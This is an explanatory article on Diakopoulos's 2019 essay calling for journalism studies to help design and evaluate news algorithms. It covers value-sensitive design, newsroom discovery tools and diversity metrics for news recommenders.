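# Nicholas Diakopoulos's "Towards a Design Orientation on Algorithms and Automation in News Production" (2019)

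## What did the essay propose, and what was it responding to?

"Towards a Design Orientation on Algorithms and Automation in News Production" is a five-page essay that Nicholas Diakopoulos published in 2019 in the academic journal *Digital Journalism*. It concerns the software newsrooms use to find, write and distribute stories. Diakopoulos argues that journalism studies, the academic field that examines how journalists work and how news affects society, should adopt a design orientation, meaning that its scholars should help shape news technology as well as study it. He says they should also develop rigorous criteria and metrics for judging that technology.

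Diakopoulos is a computer scientist at Northwestern University who studies journalism and was a science reporting fellow at the *Sacramento Bee* in the summer of 2009. In 2019 he also published a book, *Automating the News*, and a short contribution to a journal forum on AI and journalism. Both cover the essay's themes, and the book gives much of the reasoning at length.

### The special issue

The essay is a commentary on other people's research. In May 2018, scholars presented 29 papers at a two-day conference in Munich on algorithms, automation and news. A special issue of *Digital Journalism* followed. Its editors, Thurman, Lewis and Kunert, introduced its nine research articles, about a third of the conference programme, in *Algorithms, Automation, and News* (2019). Diakopoulos's essay comes last in the issue and cites all nine. The editors later reissued the collection as a book of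 the same name (2021), where the essay is chapter 11.

Three terms recur throughout the special issue. In *Hybridization*, the first chapter of his book, Diakopoulos (2019) defines an algorithm as a series of steps that someone undertakes to solve a problem or reach a defined outcome. By this definition, a cooking recipe is an algorithm. Automation is a device or system that does, wholly or in part, something a person did before or could conceivably do, and news automation is the use of such systems in journalism. The words "in part" matter because few of the systems in the special issue run without people.

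The third term, computational journalism, dates from 2006. Thurman and colleagues use it for all uses of computing in journalism. Diakopoulos defines it more narrowly, as "information and knowledge production with, by, and about algorithms that embraces journalistic values". Journalistic values are the principles journalists believe their work should serve, such as accuracy, independence, transparency and public service. Under this definition, a program that picked headlines purely for clicks would presumably not be computational journalism, even if newspapers used it.

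News organizations have used algorithms at every stage of news production. In news gathering, the Reuters Tracer system assesses whether a tweet is newsworthy. In writing, a *Los Angeles Times* program produced a story whenever an earthquake reached magnitude 3.0. Jonathan Stray, a computational journalist at Columbia University and one of the special issue's authors, describes both in *Beyond the Hype*, an article for the Global Investigative Journalism Network. In distribution, news recommenders choose or rank items for each reader, and publishers have used some form of them since the 1980s.

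The field's history helps explain the timing of the essay's call for design. Early writing on computational journalism, from about 2009, concentrated on tools that might help reporters hold the powerful to account. Critics then objected that this work focused on applications and ignored the politics and economics around them, and in 2013 C. W. Anderson called for a sociology of the subject. Thurman and colleagues list Diakopoulos among these critics, so his essay is not a call to return to building tools without regard to their context. The editors wanted researchers to offer solutions as well as criticism, and recommended Stray's article as an example. Another contributor, David Caswell, complained that computational journalism had developed ad hoc, by borrowing other fields' inventions, and was poorly placed to influence how journalism adapts.

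### Journalistic values in technology

Diakopoulos says in the abstract that he reflects on two threads in the collection, the first being "the role of journalistic values in technology". He does not sort the articles by thread there, but several are clearly about the first.

In *Selling News to Audiences*, Bodó (2019) asked how European quality news media personalize the news, using software to show different stories to different people. He interviewed 16 professionals at public broadcasters and commercial publishers in depth, and he distinguishes a "platform logic" from a "news logic". A platform such as Facebook personalizes to hold people's attention, which it then sells to advertisers, and editors have little say in what it recommends. The publishers in the study wanted long-term loyalty because they had to sell subscriptions or justify a public subsidy, and they often used personalization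 to build an interest in serious news. Platforms and publishers therefore use much the same technique for different ends. The interviews are good evidence of what the publishers were aiming for, but weaker evidence of what their readers got.

Bronwyn Jones and Rhianne Jones described a harder case at the BBC, which had launched nearly a dozen newsbots, partly to reach young people. These programs deliver news automatically, sometimes through conversation. Some ran on the BBC's own website and others on Twitter, Facebook and Telegram, so outside companies helped develop and host a public service. The BBC had begun to develop strategies to preserve its public service values. Heather Ford and Jonathon Hutchinson found the same dependence at the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, whose newsbot relied on Facebook and a company called Chatfuel, and they asked who gets to own and use the public's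 data. A news organization can have clear values and still lack the control to build them into its bots. Jones and Jones also noted that there was very little robust evidence that such bots reach new audiences.

In a conceptual article, Matt Carlson borrows the idea of mechanical objectivity, the belief that a machine can represent the world free of human subjectivity, from Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison's history of scientific photography. Nineteenth-century scientists hoped the camera could do this, early twentieth-century newspapers hoped the same of photojournalism, and Carlson finds the same hope in claims about news algorithms. The comparison suggests why values in technology are easy to overlook, because readers who think a ranking is neutral have no reason to ask whose judgement went into it. Natali Helberger's article on the democratic purposes of news recommenders also belongs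 to this thread.

Values enter a program through the four kinds of judgement Diakopoulos lists in his book, which are prioritizing, classifying, associating and filtering. Each requires a criterion that somebody has to choose. A program that summarizes an article must first select the representative sentences and then rank them by importance, and neither "representative" nor "important" has a demonstrably correct definition. When a program learns from data, the data contain these choices. The *New York Times* moderates comments with the help of a classifier trained on comments its moderators had flagged as toxic. Research has found that men and women rate toxicity in subtly different ways, so if men label most of the examples, the classifier's decisions will reflect their view.

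Diakopoulos treats this as an opportunity as well as a hazard. In the forum contribution, he describes ModBot, a system the *Washington Post* launched in 2017 to decide which reader comments should stay. Abusive language counts against a comment, but the designers deliberately set a higher threshold for what counts as abuse when the target is a public figure, because a forum for public debate has to allow criticism of public figures. Because the newspaper built its own tool, it could put this professional norm into the code. He adds in the book that programmers must state their criteria in advance. A program that searches a dataset for story leads needs a mathematically precise definition of newsworthiness, and once people have written that definition down, they can debate and change it.

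Stray is less hopeful on this point. Writing for GIJN, he argues that criteria a programmer sets by hand will always be somewhat arbitrary and inflexible, while a system that learns from past human choices will silently repeat any bias in past coverage. He sees no perfect solution. I think the two positions are compatible only if someone keeps checking and revising the criteria after the system is in use, which already suggests a need for evaluation.

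### Hybridization

The abstract's other theme is "the hybridization of human and machine effort in news production workflows", which means dividing and combining the work of people and machines to produce news.

Stray's *Making Artificial Intelligence Work for Investigative Journalism* (2019) surveyed what AI had done for investigative reporting and found that only a few stories had used it, in relatively narrow ways. In his summary for GIJN, he put the number of successes at about a dozen. One was an *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* investigation of doctors who had sexually abused patients and continued to practise. The newspaper collected over 100,000 disciplinary records, a machine-learning program picked out 6,000 likely cases, and reporters then read and categorized them.

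The example also shows why such work is expensive. The newspaper had no second set of 100,000 unread disciplinary records to analyze, so it could not spread the cost of its custom program over many stories as a business would. Even "public" data often has to be requested, negotiated for or bought. And a newspaper cannot publicly accuse someone of wrongdoing based only on a model that is right 95% of the time, so people must check the output by hand, which reduces the time saved. In Stray's view, the best near-term use was the dull work of preparing data. Extracting figures from thousands of differently formatted documents, or deciding whether two records refer to the same company, takes reporters longer than the analysis does.

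Marko Milosavljević and Igor Vobič studied hybridization by interviewing editors in Britain and Germany, who were neither euphoric nor gloomy about automation. The editors thought it fit some of the profession's ideals, such as timeliness, but was in tension with others, including autonomy and objectivity. They still saw human journalists as dominant in news production, and Milosavljević and Vobič expected a "hybrid state" in which people and machines both shape the work. These views came from people who run newsrooms, at a time when their business departments wanted to cut labour costs. In a second article, Jones and Jones described what this mixture can feel like for journalists lower in the organization. BBC journalists were "writing for machines", turning ordinary information into structured data that software could later recombine.

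Diakopoulos's main example is the Panama Papers, the 2016 investigation of offshore companies that drew on 11.5 million leaked documents. About thirty computers working in parallel converted the documents into searchable text, and close to 400 journalists decided what to search for and what the results meant. Diakopoulos sorts the tasks by what they demand. Transcribing scanned pages takes skill, and marking a name as a person or a company means following rules. Machines do both well when the input is reliable. Working out what two companies intend by their dealings takes knowledge and tolerance of ambiguity, so he left that to people. He relied on the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, who had argued that humans keep an advantage in complex communication and expert thinking. Hybrid work was already common by then, with roughly a quarter of Bloomberg News content involving some automation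 as of 2018.

Diakopoulos also cited an estimate, in Digiday's interview *Robot attack*, that technology could automate only 15% of a reporter's job and 9% of an editor's. In the notes to his book, Diakopoulos (2019) attributes the figures to a 2017 report from the McKinsey Global Institute. They are the shares of working time that already demonstrated technology could automate, not a forecast of how many people would lose their jobs. He expected journalism jobs as a whole to be stable while machines took over particular tasks and new tasks appeared, such as writing the templates for automated stories.

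The 15% and 9% estimates are of very little use for judging what machines can do in a newsroom in 2026, because they predate the large language models that current AI systems run on. In 2019 Stray wrote that AI was not up to summarizing legal documents or compiling background on a list of companies, but current models do both routinely. Diakopoulos told Digiday that AI could not listen and respond, but voice models now hold spoken conversations.

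The idea that the work would be shared has held up better, at least in investigative journalism. According to CNTI's June 2026 briefing, *AI Applications in Investigative Journalism*, investigative journalists tend to see AI more as support for time-consuming tasks than as a substitute for labour, and keep source-building and persuasion for themselves. This is partly because AI systems work from existing data and cannot produce or verify new information that is not yet available in digital form. But each investigation is different and the legal stakes are high, so the finding does not extend to routine reports or copy editing, where automation faces far fewer obstacles.

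### The argument in steps

Put together, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. People build values into technology, whether or not they mean to.
2. News work will combine people and machines.
3. Scholars who want good outcomes should therefore help to design the systems.
4. Designers need criteria that tell them whether one system is better than another.

Proposals 3 and 4 are in the essay's abstract, where Diakopoulos presents them as the way to make "further progress" on values and hybridization. The abstract names values and hybridization only as themes of the special issue. Claims 1 and 2, and the reasons for them, are in the book and the forum contribution.

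Premises 1 and 2 alone do not establish 3. They show that somebody's values will end up in news software and that somebody will have to decide which tasks to automate, but that somebody might be a newspaper's own developers or a vendor. In the forum contribution, Diakopoulos partly closes the gap by warning that if journalists do not put their values into the technology, the values of platforms and of people outside the editorial side will take their place. This is a good reason for news organizations to build or commission their own tools, as the *Washington Post* did. The case for involving scholars also requires that they bring something a newsroom lacks. Diakopoulos proposes that they bring method, and recommends that people who study journalism borrow from human-computer interaction, a field then almost forty years old that studies how people use computers and designs systems for them.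 Its methods include value-sensitive design, which takes account of human values throughout the design of a technology, and task analysis, which breaks a large job into parts so that a designer can see which of them a machine could do.

The call for criteria is hard to meet because a hybrid system has to satisfy parties with different interests. In the book, Diakopoulos says that audiences want quality and accuracy, journalists want autonomy and satisfaction in their work, and news organizations have to consider their finances. He divides quality into accuracy, comprehensiveness, currency, reliability and validity. An evaluator could perhaps count errors, but it is much less clear how to measure a journalist's autonomy, or how many errors a gain in autonomy would be worth. Without an agreed way to make such trade-offs, two evaluators with the same measurements could still disagree about which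 system is better because they weigh the parties' interests differently.

### Design and evaluation

The research agenda has two main tasks, designing news technology and evaluating it. "Design" here has the broad meaning given in *The Future of Design + Journalism* (Aitamurto, Borges-Rey and Diakopoulos, 2023), the process or outcome of producing specifications for things people make, including services and processes. A plan for dividing work between an editor and a program is a design in this sense.

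In 2019, Diakopoulos asked how an interface should work if editors have to "edit at scale", with thousands of machine-written stories arriving at once, and how people can keep control of such a system and uphold its standards. The book calls for a "design science" of human-computer workflows and describes an experiment in which Microsoft researchers split the reporting of local events among a reporter, a curator, a writer and a workforce manager, who coordinated by email or Twitter. The people in the reporter role often lacked the background to know how to cover an event, because splitting the job had also split up the knowledge needed to do it. A designer must therefore manage the dependencies between tasks, and combining the results has to take less effort than having one person do the whole job. Stray's one-off investigations show how hard it can be to keep that effort low enough.

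In the abstract, Diakopoulos asks for "rigorous evaluation criteria and metrics" that will help both scholarship and practice, but he names none. The book gives one minimum standard, that the output of a hybrid workflow should be on a par with that of older ways of producing news.

Diakopoulos probably does not want design to replace the descriptive work that most journalism scholars do. The abstract does not settle the question, but in his forum contribution from the same year he called for more descriptive research, writing that much remained to be done on the new kinds of work AI creates in newsrooms and on the roles and tasks of the journalists involved. Andrea Guzman's companion essay in the forum also urged media scholars to cross disciplinary boundaries. Four years later, Aitamurto and colleagues wrote that knowledge gained through design "complements other empirical or critical approaches".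 Designers also need descriptive research, because they must know what a reporter does before they can divide the job between a person and a program.

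## How does value-sensitive design work, and how does it apply to news?

Batya Friedman and her colleagues at the University of Washington have been developing value-sensitive design since the mid-1990s so that designers consider values from the start instead of waiting for complaints after release. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning, 2006) sets out the method's main features and defines a value as something a person or group considers important in life. This definition includes things as different as morning tea and clean air, but the method concentrates on values with moral weight, such as privacy and fairness.

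The essay is only indirectly linked to this method. It does not cite Friedman, although Diakopoulos cites the 2006 account in his book. It cites Shilton's *Values and Ethics in Human-Computer Interaction* (2018), which reviews thirty years of research on values in technology design. It also cites *HCI for Accurate, Impartial and Transparent Journalism* (2019), a workshop that Diakopoulos organized with Tanja Aitamurto and six others at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. The organizers asked how their field could support accuracy, impartiality and transparency in journalism. Diakopoulos was therefore drawing on the wider research on values in design, but not necessarily following Friedman's procedure.

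### Three kinds of investigation

Designers who follow the method carry out three kinds of investigation and move back and forth between them. In a conceptual investigation, they work out whom the technology will affect, which values are at stake and what each value means. In an empirical investigation, they use interviews, surveys, experiments or observation to learn how people understand those values and how people act in practice. In a technical investigation, they either examine which values an existing system helps or hinders, or build a system that supports those values better.

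An early project on cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer, used all three. The researchers first drew on the literature about human research subjects to break informed consent into five conditions: a person must receive accurate information about benefits and harms, understand it, be competent to decide, be free from coercion, and have a clear chance to accept or decline. They then checked how well the Netscape and Internet Explorer browsers had met these conditions since 1995. The browsers had improved, but in 1999 they still accepted all cookies by default without notifying new users.

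The researchers next built a cookie manager for the Mozilla browser, with a sidebar that showed each cookie as a site set it. Their evaluations led them to add a sixth condition, minimal distraction, because people who face constant requests for consent may start answering by rote. This changed their definition of the value they started with, which is why Friedman and her colleagues want designers to repeat the investigations.

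The method also separates direct stakeholders, who use a system or its output, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected by the system but never use it. Friedman and colleagues give the example of medical records systems, whose designers have often considered insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses but given too little attention to patients' privacy. Similarly, a reporter who searches court records with a program is a direct stakeholder, and the people who appear in the records are indirect ones. Almost anyone could count as an indirect stakeholder, so the founders advise giving priority to people the system affects strongly and to large groups it affects somewhat.

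When values conflict, designers should usually treat the conflict as a constraint on the design rather than choose one value over the other. A blurred video feed of an office, for example, gives colleagues some awareness of one another while protecting more privacy than a sharp one would.

### Ten values in newsroom tools

In *Values as Problems, Principles, and Tensions in Sociotechnical System Design for Journalism*, Nishal and Diakopoulos (2025) examined how design research for newsrooms had dealt with values. They screened 1,406 records, read 308 papers in full and analysed 93. To qualify, a paper had to contribute a tool or practice, a set of user requirements, a design method or an evaluation with users. The review covered the gathering and production of news but not its distribution, which excluded most work on news recommenders.

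Most of the papers rejected after a full reading described how people used a technology without suggesting how to design one. This suggests that much research on news technology still didn't address design.

Nishal coded the papers and found 36 themes, which the two authors reduced to ten values: independence, accuracy, objectivity, comprehensive coverage, transparency and accountability, creative gratification, efficiency, inclusivity, privacy and newsworthiness. Other researchers might have grouped the themes differently. Efficiency, for instance, is more a necessity of working with little time and money than a journalistic ideal.

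Their main finding is that designers use a value both to define the problem a tool should solve and to guide how the tool solves it. For example, accountability defines the problem when reporters need help investigating the powerful, and it guides the solution when designers make the reporters' own software answerable to its users. The table gives examples from the review for four of the values.

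| Value | As a problem | As a guide to the solution | A conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Reporters need reliable leads from social media and sensor data | Show the source sentences behind a machine-written headline | Relying on familiar, verified sources brings in fewer new voices |
| Transparency and accountability | Reporters need help auditing political advertising and government documents | Explain to readers how editors and algorithms select stories | Documenting the process takes journalists' time |
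| Creative gratification | Template-based writing systems frustrate reporters | Automate rule-based tasks and leave interpretation to people | Creative work competes with the demand for speed |
| Privacy | Newsrooms must protect sensitive data | Let volunteer contributors control their location data | Protecting a source limits what a newsroom can tell readers |

The distinction is useful because a tool can serve accountability as a goal but violate it as a design principle. For example, a program might help reporters expose a corrupt official but give them no way to check how it reached its results.

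Nishal and Diakopoulos ran their search on 9 August 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, so the 93 papers contain little work on generative AI. They expect the same conflicts to remain relevant, which seems likely. But most of the tools in the sample gave a reporter more chances to intervene than a system that reads the documents, picks the story and drafts it. Features that protected a reporter's judgement in those tools may not be enough in such a system.

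### An example: a tool that suggests story leads

Suppose a local newspaper wants a program that searches council documents and points reporters to possible stories. Diakopoulos calls this computational news discovery. The value at stake is independence, which in the review means the ability to act without influence from forces outside journalism, including tools and algorithms. Reporters might compromise it by letting the program's suggestions determine what the newspaper covers.

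Nishal and Diakopoulos found several features that designers use to counter this danger. The program can offer a varied set of leads and let the reporter choose, instead of recommending one. It can mark each lead with ratings or short text cues about its newsworthiness, and let reporters adjust those indicators to suit their beat. The newspaper can also write guidelines for using the tool and train its staff.

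These features help only if reporters notice the tool's influence, and reporters may not notice it. Nishal and Diakopoulos cite a study by Yael de Haan and colleagues in which journalists gave up some autonomy without realizing it, as AI-based tools subtly changed how they gathered news. A designer might make the tool show why each lead appeared and which kinds of documents it had not searched.

Each of these protections takes time, and the newspaper presumably wanted the program to save time. A reporter who compares twenty leads, adjusts the indicators and opens the original documents may save very little. The designer could show five leads with the relevant passage from each document and keep the rest one click away. Value-sensitive design encourages this sort of compromise, but a busy reporter may never look beyond the first five.

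Transparency can support or undermine journalists' independence, depending on who receives the explanation. Reporters who know how the program ranks leads are more independent because they can disagree with its rankings. But explaining to readers why the newspaper chose a story can work against independence. Nishal and Diakopoulos cite research by Md Momen Bhuiyan and colleagues, who described journalists trying to reconcile their freedom to make editorial choices with audience demands for openness about them. Long explanations can also overwhelm readers. A reasonable compromise would be to tell readers that software found the lead and which records it searched, but keep discussions of rejected stories private.

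So far the example has considered only reporters, managers and readers, but the tool's indirect stakeholders also include residents whose problems never reach a council document. A neighbourhood that files few complaints will produce few leads, no matter how carefully the designers protect the reporter's independence. The designers would have to notice this in the conceptual investigation, because the tool's users might never mention it in interviews.

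### Whose values count?

People in the same organization can want different things from a tool. These disagreements are easier to see in news distribution, which the review left out. In *Safeguarding the Journalistic DNA* (2021), Bastian, Helberger and Makhortykh report interviews from 2018 and 2019 with 17 people at two newspapers that were designing or redesigning their news recommenders, *Het Financieele Dagblad* (FD) in the Netherlands and *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* in Switzerland. They interviewed seven journalists, five product managers or owners, three data scientists and two user-experience researchers. After some open questions, they gave each person 34 cards, each naming a value, and asked which values mattered most in designing a recommender.

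Nearly everyone agreed that editorial autonomy mattered, but they disagreed about where to protect it. Journalists wanted it built into the design of the recommender, while others saw it as a principle for the whole organization. One user-experience researcher thought journalists would have to give up some of it. Journalists also worried that the news would become too personal, whereas the technical and product staff saw personal relevance as the reason to build a recommender.

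People could also agree on a word and mean different things by it. Data scientists connected trust with responsible use of data, user-experience researchers with transparency, and journalists and product managers with good journalism. Members of a team could therefore all adopt trust as a design goal but have different systems in mind.

An example from FD shows what such a team might overlook. The newspaper had investigated misconduct by the head of a large Dutch company. Its editors thought the story was sound and worth publishing, but they knew it would destroy his career. In print, they could give it a less prominent place or leave out the large photograph. A journalist could not see how a recommender would make that judgement, since many readers would want to click on the story. In Friedman's terms, the executive is an indirect stakeholder, and a recommender based only on readers' interests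 would not factor in the effect on him.

Bastian and colleagues concluded that no single algorithmic solution would suit every newsroom and that each organization should first identify its own core values. The interviews support this reasonably well, since staff disagreed internally even at two quality newspapers with similar aims. They are weaker evidence about differences between professions, because the sample included only two user-experience researchers and all the journalists worked at FD. The researchers also interviewed no readers, so their findings on "audience-centred" values reflect what newspaper staff believed readers wanted.

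The founders of value-sensitive design offer some help with disagreements of this kind. In *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017) advise teams to keep separate lists of the values the project has promised to support, the designers' own values and the values of other stakeholders. One team building a city-planning simulation leaned towards protecting the environment, but the project had promised to treat economic development even-handedly, so the team scheduled regular design reviews to check that it kept that promise.

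Value-sensitive design also includes a procedure called "value dams and flows". A team first discards any option that even a small share of stakeholders strongly object to, then favours the remaining options that many stakeholders like. A team designing a news recommender might rule out tracking readers' location and favour a button that explains each recommendation. The procedure is practical, but it gives a determined minority a veto. If a team applied it strictly, a few journalists who refused to give up any autonomy could stop a newspaper from building a recommender, even if its readers wanted one.

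### When respect for values is only on the surface

Caitlin Petre studied Chartbeat, an analytics tool for journalists. According to Nishal and Diakopoulos's summary of her work, the company intentionally designed the tool to obscure managerial control, show deference to journalistic values and be habit-forming. The design took away journalists' autonomy over their work, values and time.

If this is right, journalists surveyed about whether Chartbeat respected their judgement might well have said yes, because it was designed to give that impression. An evaluator would also have to find out what managers did with the figures and whether journalists chose different stories after months of seeing them. Friedman and her colleagues anticipated part of this problem in 2006 when they told researchers to compare what people say with what they do. But that comparison requires access to a newsroom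 over a long period, and Nishal and Diakopoulos found that designers had rarely studied the long-term effects of their tools.

Involving journalists in the design does not fully solve the problem either, because whoever controls the software after launch can undo what the original designers agreed. At the Argentine newspaper *La Nación*, journalists helped design a tool that measured how audiences responded to stories. The tool later changed without their input, and their creative satisfaction and sense of job security suffered.

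### Criticisms and replies

The founders of value-sensitive design hold that a technology's features make some values easier to realize and others harder, while its actual use depends on people's goals. For example, an online calendar that shows everyone's appointments in detail makes accountability easier and privacy harder, even if nobody intended that. This is a middle position in a debate over whether technology contains values at all. Some critics doubt that it does, since people can use the same tool for good or bad ends, while the philosopher Brey (2009) defends the idea against common objections. The middle position seems right for news software too. A ranking based on clicks makes it easier for an editor to neglect serious news, but does not force the editor to do so.

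A second dispute concerns universal values. In 2006 Friedman and her colleagues claimed that people everywhere hold certain values, such as privacy, although cultures express them differently. Shilton lists whose values to consider among the field's continuing controversies. In 2012 Alan Borning, one of the method's founders, and Michael Muller recommended that its supporters temper their position on universal values. The founders' 2017 summary of their main theoretical ideas omits the universal claim and stresses culture and context. This concession matters for any list of journalistic values that researchers compile mostly from Western newsrooms.

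Others question how much designers can achieve when managers and markets have more power. The founders reply that a team can design rules as well as software. At a large software company, for example, researchers developed a shared store of knowledge and code together with policies on whether contributing would count in annual performance reviews. A newspaper could likewise forbid managers to use audience figures when they assess individual reporters. The founders also argue that people can point to a better design when told that a harmful one is the only reasonable choice. This argument helps when decision-makers are open to persuasion. It would help much less with a product like Chartbeat as Petre describes it, because the hidden control was part of the design.

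Nishal and Diakopoulos found a different weakness in how designers had applied such ideas to news. The papers they reviewed mostly dealt with the values of individuals, such as a reporter's control over a tool or a reader's wish for an explanation. Designers had given public service only partial attention, and few had tried to give communities a share in editorial decisions. They had focused on individual users because they found them easier to work with. Value-sensitive design does not require this focus, since its founders explicitly include groups, institutions and whole societies among the stakeholders.

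The most serious criticism of value-sensitive design is that it does not specify which value should take priority when values conflict. The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits argued in 2011 that it lacks an explicit ethical theory for dealing with trade-offs. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that the right balance among competing values is not obvious, and their motto is "progress, not perfection". This is a fair defence of using the method, because identifying a conflict puts a team in a better position to address it, but it is less helpful to an evaluator who must reach a verdict. Nishal and Diakopoulos suggest that their ten values could serve as evaluation criteria, but a list of values does not determine how to weigh them.

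## What tools and evaluation methods has this kind of research produced?

Researchers have built and studied tools that find story leads, and have written a good deal of advice on fitting them into newsrooms. Evaluation methods are most developed for news recommenders, where several teams now use the same family of diversity measures. For the software reporters use, researchers have mostly worked on ways for newsrooms to devise their own tests.

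### What journalists need from a lead

For *Computational News Discovery*, Diakopoulos (2020) interviewed 18 people about systems that point journalists to possible stories. Four had created such systems, seven had used them and seven had done both. One system, Newsworthy, sends newsrooms trends and anomalies it finds in public statistics. Another, Klaxon, alerts reporters when a chosen part of a web page changes. Several others pick out claims that fact-checkers could check.

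The study cites the 2019 essay but did not originate from it. Diakopoulos carried out the interviews between early 2017 and late 2018, mostly for his own reporting on the media industry, and later obtained ethics approval to reanalyse them as research.

His main finding is that following up leads takes work. A user at a radio station said that developing one Newsworthy lead took one or two people a week, in a newsroom of about 20. Discovery tools do not increase how much a newsroom can attend to, so their leads compete with every other source of stories. A local newspaper came to value its automated leads over Christmas, when little else was happening. A fact-checking team had largely stopped using its daily tip sheets because political campaigns were supplying more claims than it could check.

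The interviewees also wanted people to judge the leads. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization, used its software only to identify claims that could be checked and left staff to decide which were worth checking, because the importance of a claim changes over time. Claims about the EU mattered much more at the time of the interview than they had two years earlier, and a program trained on the older judgements would have missed that change.

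Diakopoulos drew several design recommendations from these accounts. Reporters should be able to set what a system monitors, filter its leads and adjust its definition of newsworthiness. The number and timing of leads should suit the time people have. Each lead should link to the underlying data and, like a pitch, summarize the story and why it matters.

He also warned that some kinds of newsworthiness are easier to code than others, so a system may produce many leads about statistical records and few about stories that nobody can define precisely. He suggested that editors track the overall pattern of leads and limit how far reporters can change the settings. The interviews are good evidence of what experienced users valued and complained about, but they do not test whether following the recommendations makes a tool work better.

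### Algorithm Tips

A year later, *Towards Understanding and Supporting Journalistic Practices Using Semi-Automated News Discovery Tools* (Diakopoulos, Trielli and Lee, 2021) reported on tests of Algorithm Tips, a tool that drew heavily on those recommendations. It helps journalists find out how US governments use algorithms, for example to score defendants before trial. This study also cites the essay, although the team had piloted a first version of the tool in early 2017, before the essay was published.

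1. Each weekend a program searched US government websites for 67 terms, such as "predictive analytics" and "risk assessment", and collected up to 100 results for each.
2. A classifier trained on 527 hand-labelled documents ranked the results by relevance.
3. A journalism undergraduate read 40 documents a week, about 5% of the total. She discarded the irrelevant ones and wrote a title and short summary for each of the rest.
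4. Five paid online workers rated each lead for possible harm to society, number of people affected, potential for controversy and surprise.
5. Journalists received the leads by email alert and could search, filter and flag them on a website.

Among the labelled documents, about 15 of the 25 that the classifier ranked highest were relevant, compared with 10 or 11 in a random 25. The ranking usefully reduces the student's work, but "relevant" means only that a document describes a government algorithm, and most such documents are not news.

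To learn about news value, the team gave the tool to eight professional journalists for eight weeks and then interviewed them. The journalists treated the leads as starting points and liked having a direct link to the government document. Several said that browsing the list had taught them how widely governments use algorithms. Their views of what was interesting did not always match the tool's selections. One wanted algorithms that rank individuals and was not interested in those about water quality. Others thought the team's definition of an algorithm was too broad because it included scorecards that officials fill in by hand.

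Journalists had mixed reactions to the crowd ratings. One read closely only the leads that scored above four for controversy. Another formed an opinion first and looked again if the crowd's scores were much higher. Most found the crowd workers' written reasons shallow or redundant, and several said journalists should make the final judgement.

The study does not show whether the tool leads to more published stories, a question Diakopoulos and colleagues left to longer studies. Several participants were too busy with other projects to start a story during the eight weeks. All eight participants already had a professional interest in government algorithms, and no comparison group worked without the tool.

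Running the system cost about $800 a month, mostly for labour, which the team called unavoidable because AI could not yet reach an acceptable quality without it. Current language models can do much of the student's work cheaply, but the records requests and interviews that turn a lead into an investigation remain expensive. Cheaper leads could make matters worse for a newsroom that already has more than it can follow up, so the number of leads would be a poor measure of success.

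Nishal, Sinchai and Diakopoulos later built a prototype news discovery tool for science journalists, described in *Understanding Practices around Computational News Discovery Tools* (2023). They too used it mainly to learn how such a tool might help reporters and change their habits.

### Why newsroom tools go unused

A useful tool may never become part of anyone's routine. Gutierrez Lopez, Porlezza and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *A Question of Design*, with 22 participants from two London newsrooms. Sixteen worked at the BBC, eleven as journalists or editors and five as technologists who led the development of new systems. The other six were journalists at *The Times*. The researchers interviewed 17 participants and observed the other five, all BBC journalists, at work.

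Many of the obstacles were mundane. Few journalists had time to get a login for a new system and learn to use it. Some software required a manager's permission to install, whereas Google was already available. One BBC journalist preferred tools with an "idiot's guide" to a training session that would take her off the rota for two hours. She used an in-house system to see how many people had read a story, but her team ignored its more advanced analysis because acting on it would take too much effort for the kind of stories they produced. She also saw no chance of journalists sharing information with other teams if it meant giving up their scoops.

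One tool, an extremely simple transcription program, did spread among journalists on its own because it immediately saved them work.

Gutierrez Lopez and colleagues identified five design strategies among the technologists:

- **Keep editorial judgement in the loop.** An audience system reports data, and a person decides what to do about it.
- **Build journalistic values into the AI.** One team chose models that performed less well technically but complied better with BBC values.
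- **Bring relevant data into existing routines.** A project manager presented audience figures at early morning meetings.
- **Make adoption easier.** Designers shadowed journalists and tested successive prototypes with them.
- **Form partnerships.** Content editors joined the data science team for a period, and former journalists explained each side's needs to the other.

The second strategy was less settled than the list suggests. Another BBC technologist said his team almost always built tools for a specific job and did not try to build in editorial judgements such as impartiality. This is reasonable for a translation tool, because a journalist can check the result before using it. It would not work for a recommender that arranges each reader's page without an editor checking it.

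The strategies are mostly the technologists' own accounts of good practice, and the researchers did not measure whether the strategies increased adoption. All five technologists worked at the BBC, which has a public service remit and a history of in-house research that few newspapers share. The Google News Initiative funded the study, which may matter for its findings on how much journalists relied on Google. One investigative journalist in the study worried that Google's business model skews its search results. The paper does not cite the essay, so it makes a separate case for close work between journalists and technologists.

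### From a democratic ideal to a number

Research on diversity in news recommenders is the clearest example of turning a journalistic value into a measurement. It began with *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (2019), another article in the special issue, in which Natali Helberger asked how recommenders would have to be designed to advance the values of a democratic society. Her answer depends on which of four models of democracy one has in mind.

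A team that included Helberger then proposed five measures in *Recommenders with a mission* (2020). Calibration compares recommendations with a reader's past reading. Fragmentation compares what different readers receive. Activation measures how emotional the articles are, representation measures the mix of political viewpoints, and alternative voices measures the presence of people from minority groups.

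Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022) put all five measures on a common scale from 0 to 1 in *RADio*. The table gives their summary of the models and what each model would require on three of the measures.

| Model | What the recommender should do | Fragmentation | Activation | Representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Support personal development and autonomy | High | No target | No target |
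| Participatory | Help people act as citizens | Low | Medium | Reflects the available articles |
| Deliberative | Foster debate by presenting views equally and neutrally | Low | Low | Equal |
| Critical | Challenge the status quo and existing injustice | No target | High | Inverse of the available articles |

Every RADio score compares two distributions. Q is the mix of items in the recommended list, and P is the mix in a reference set, such as all the articles available that day. The score is the square root of a quantity called the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

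D(P, Q) = √[ H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q) ]

M is the average of P and Q. H is entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution is spread. It equals −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of each category. With two categories, H is 1 for an even split and 0 if everything falls into one of them.

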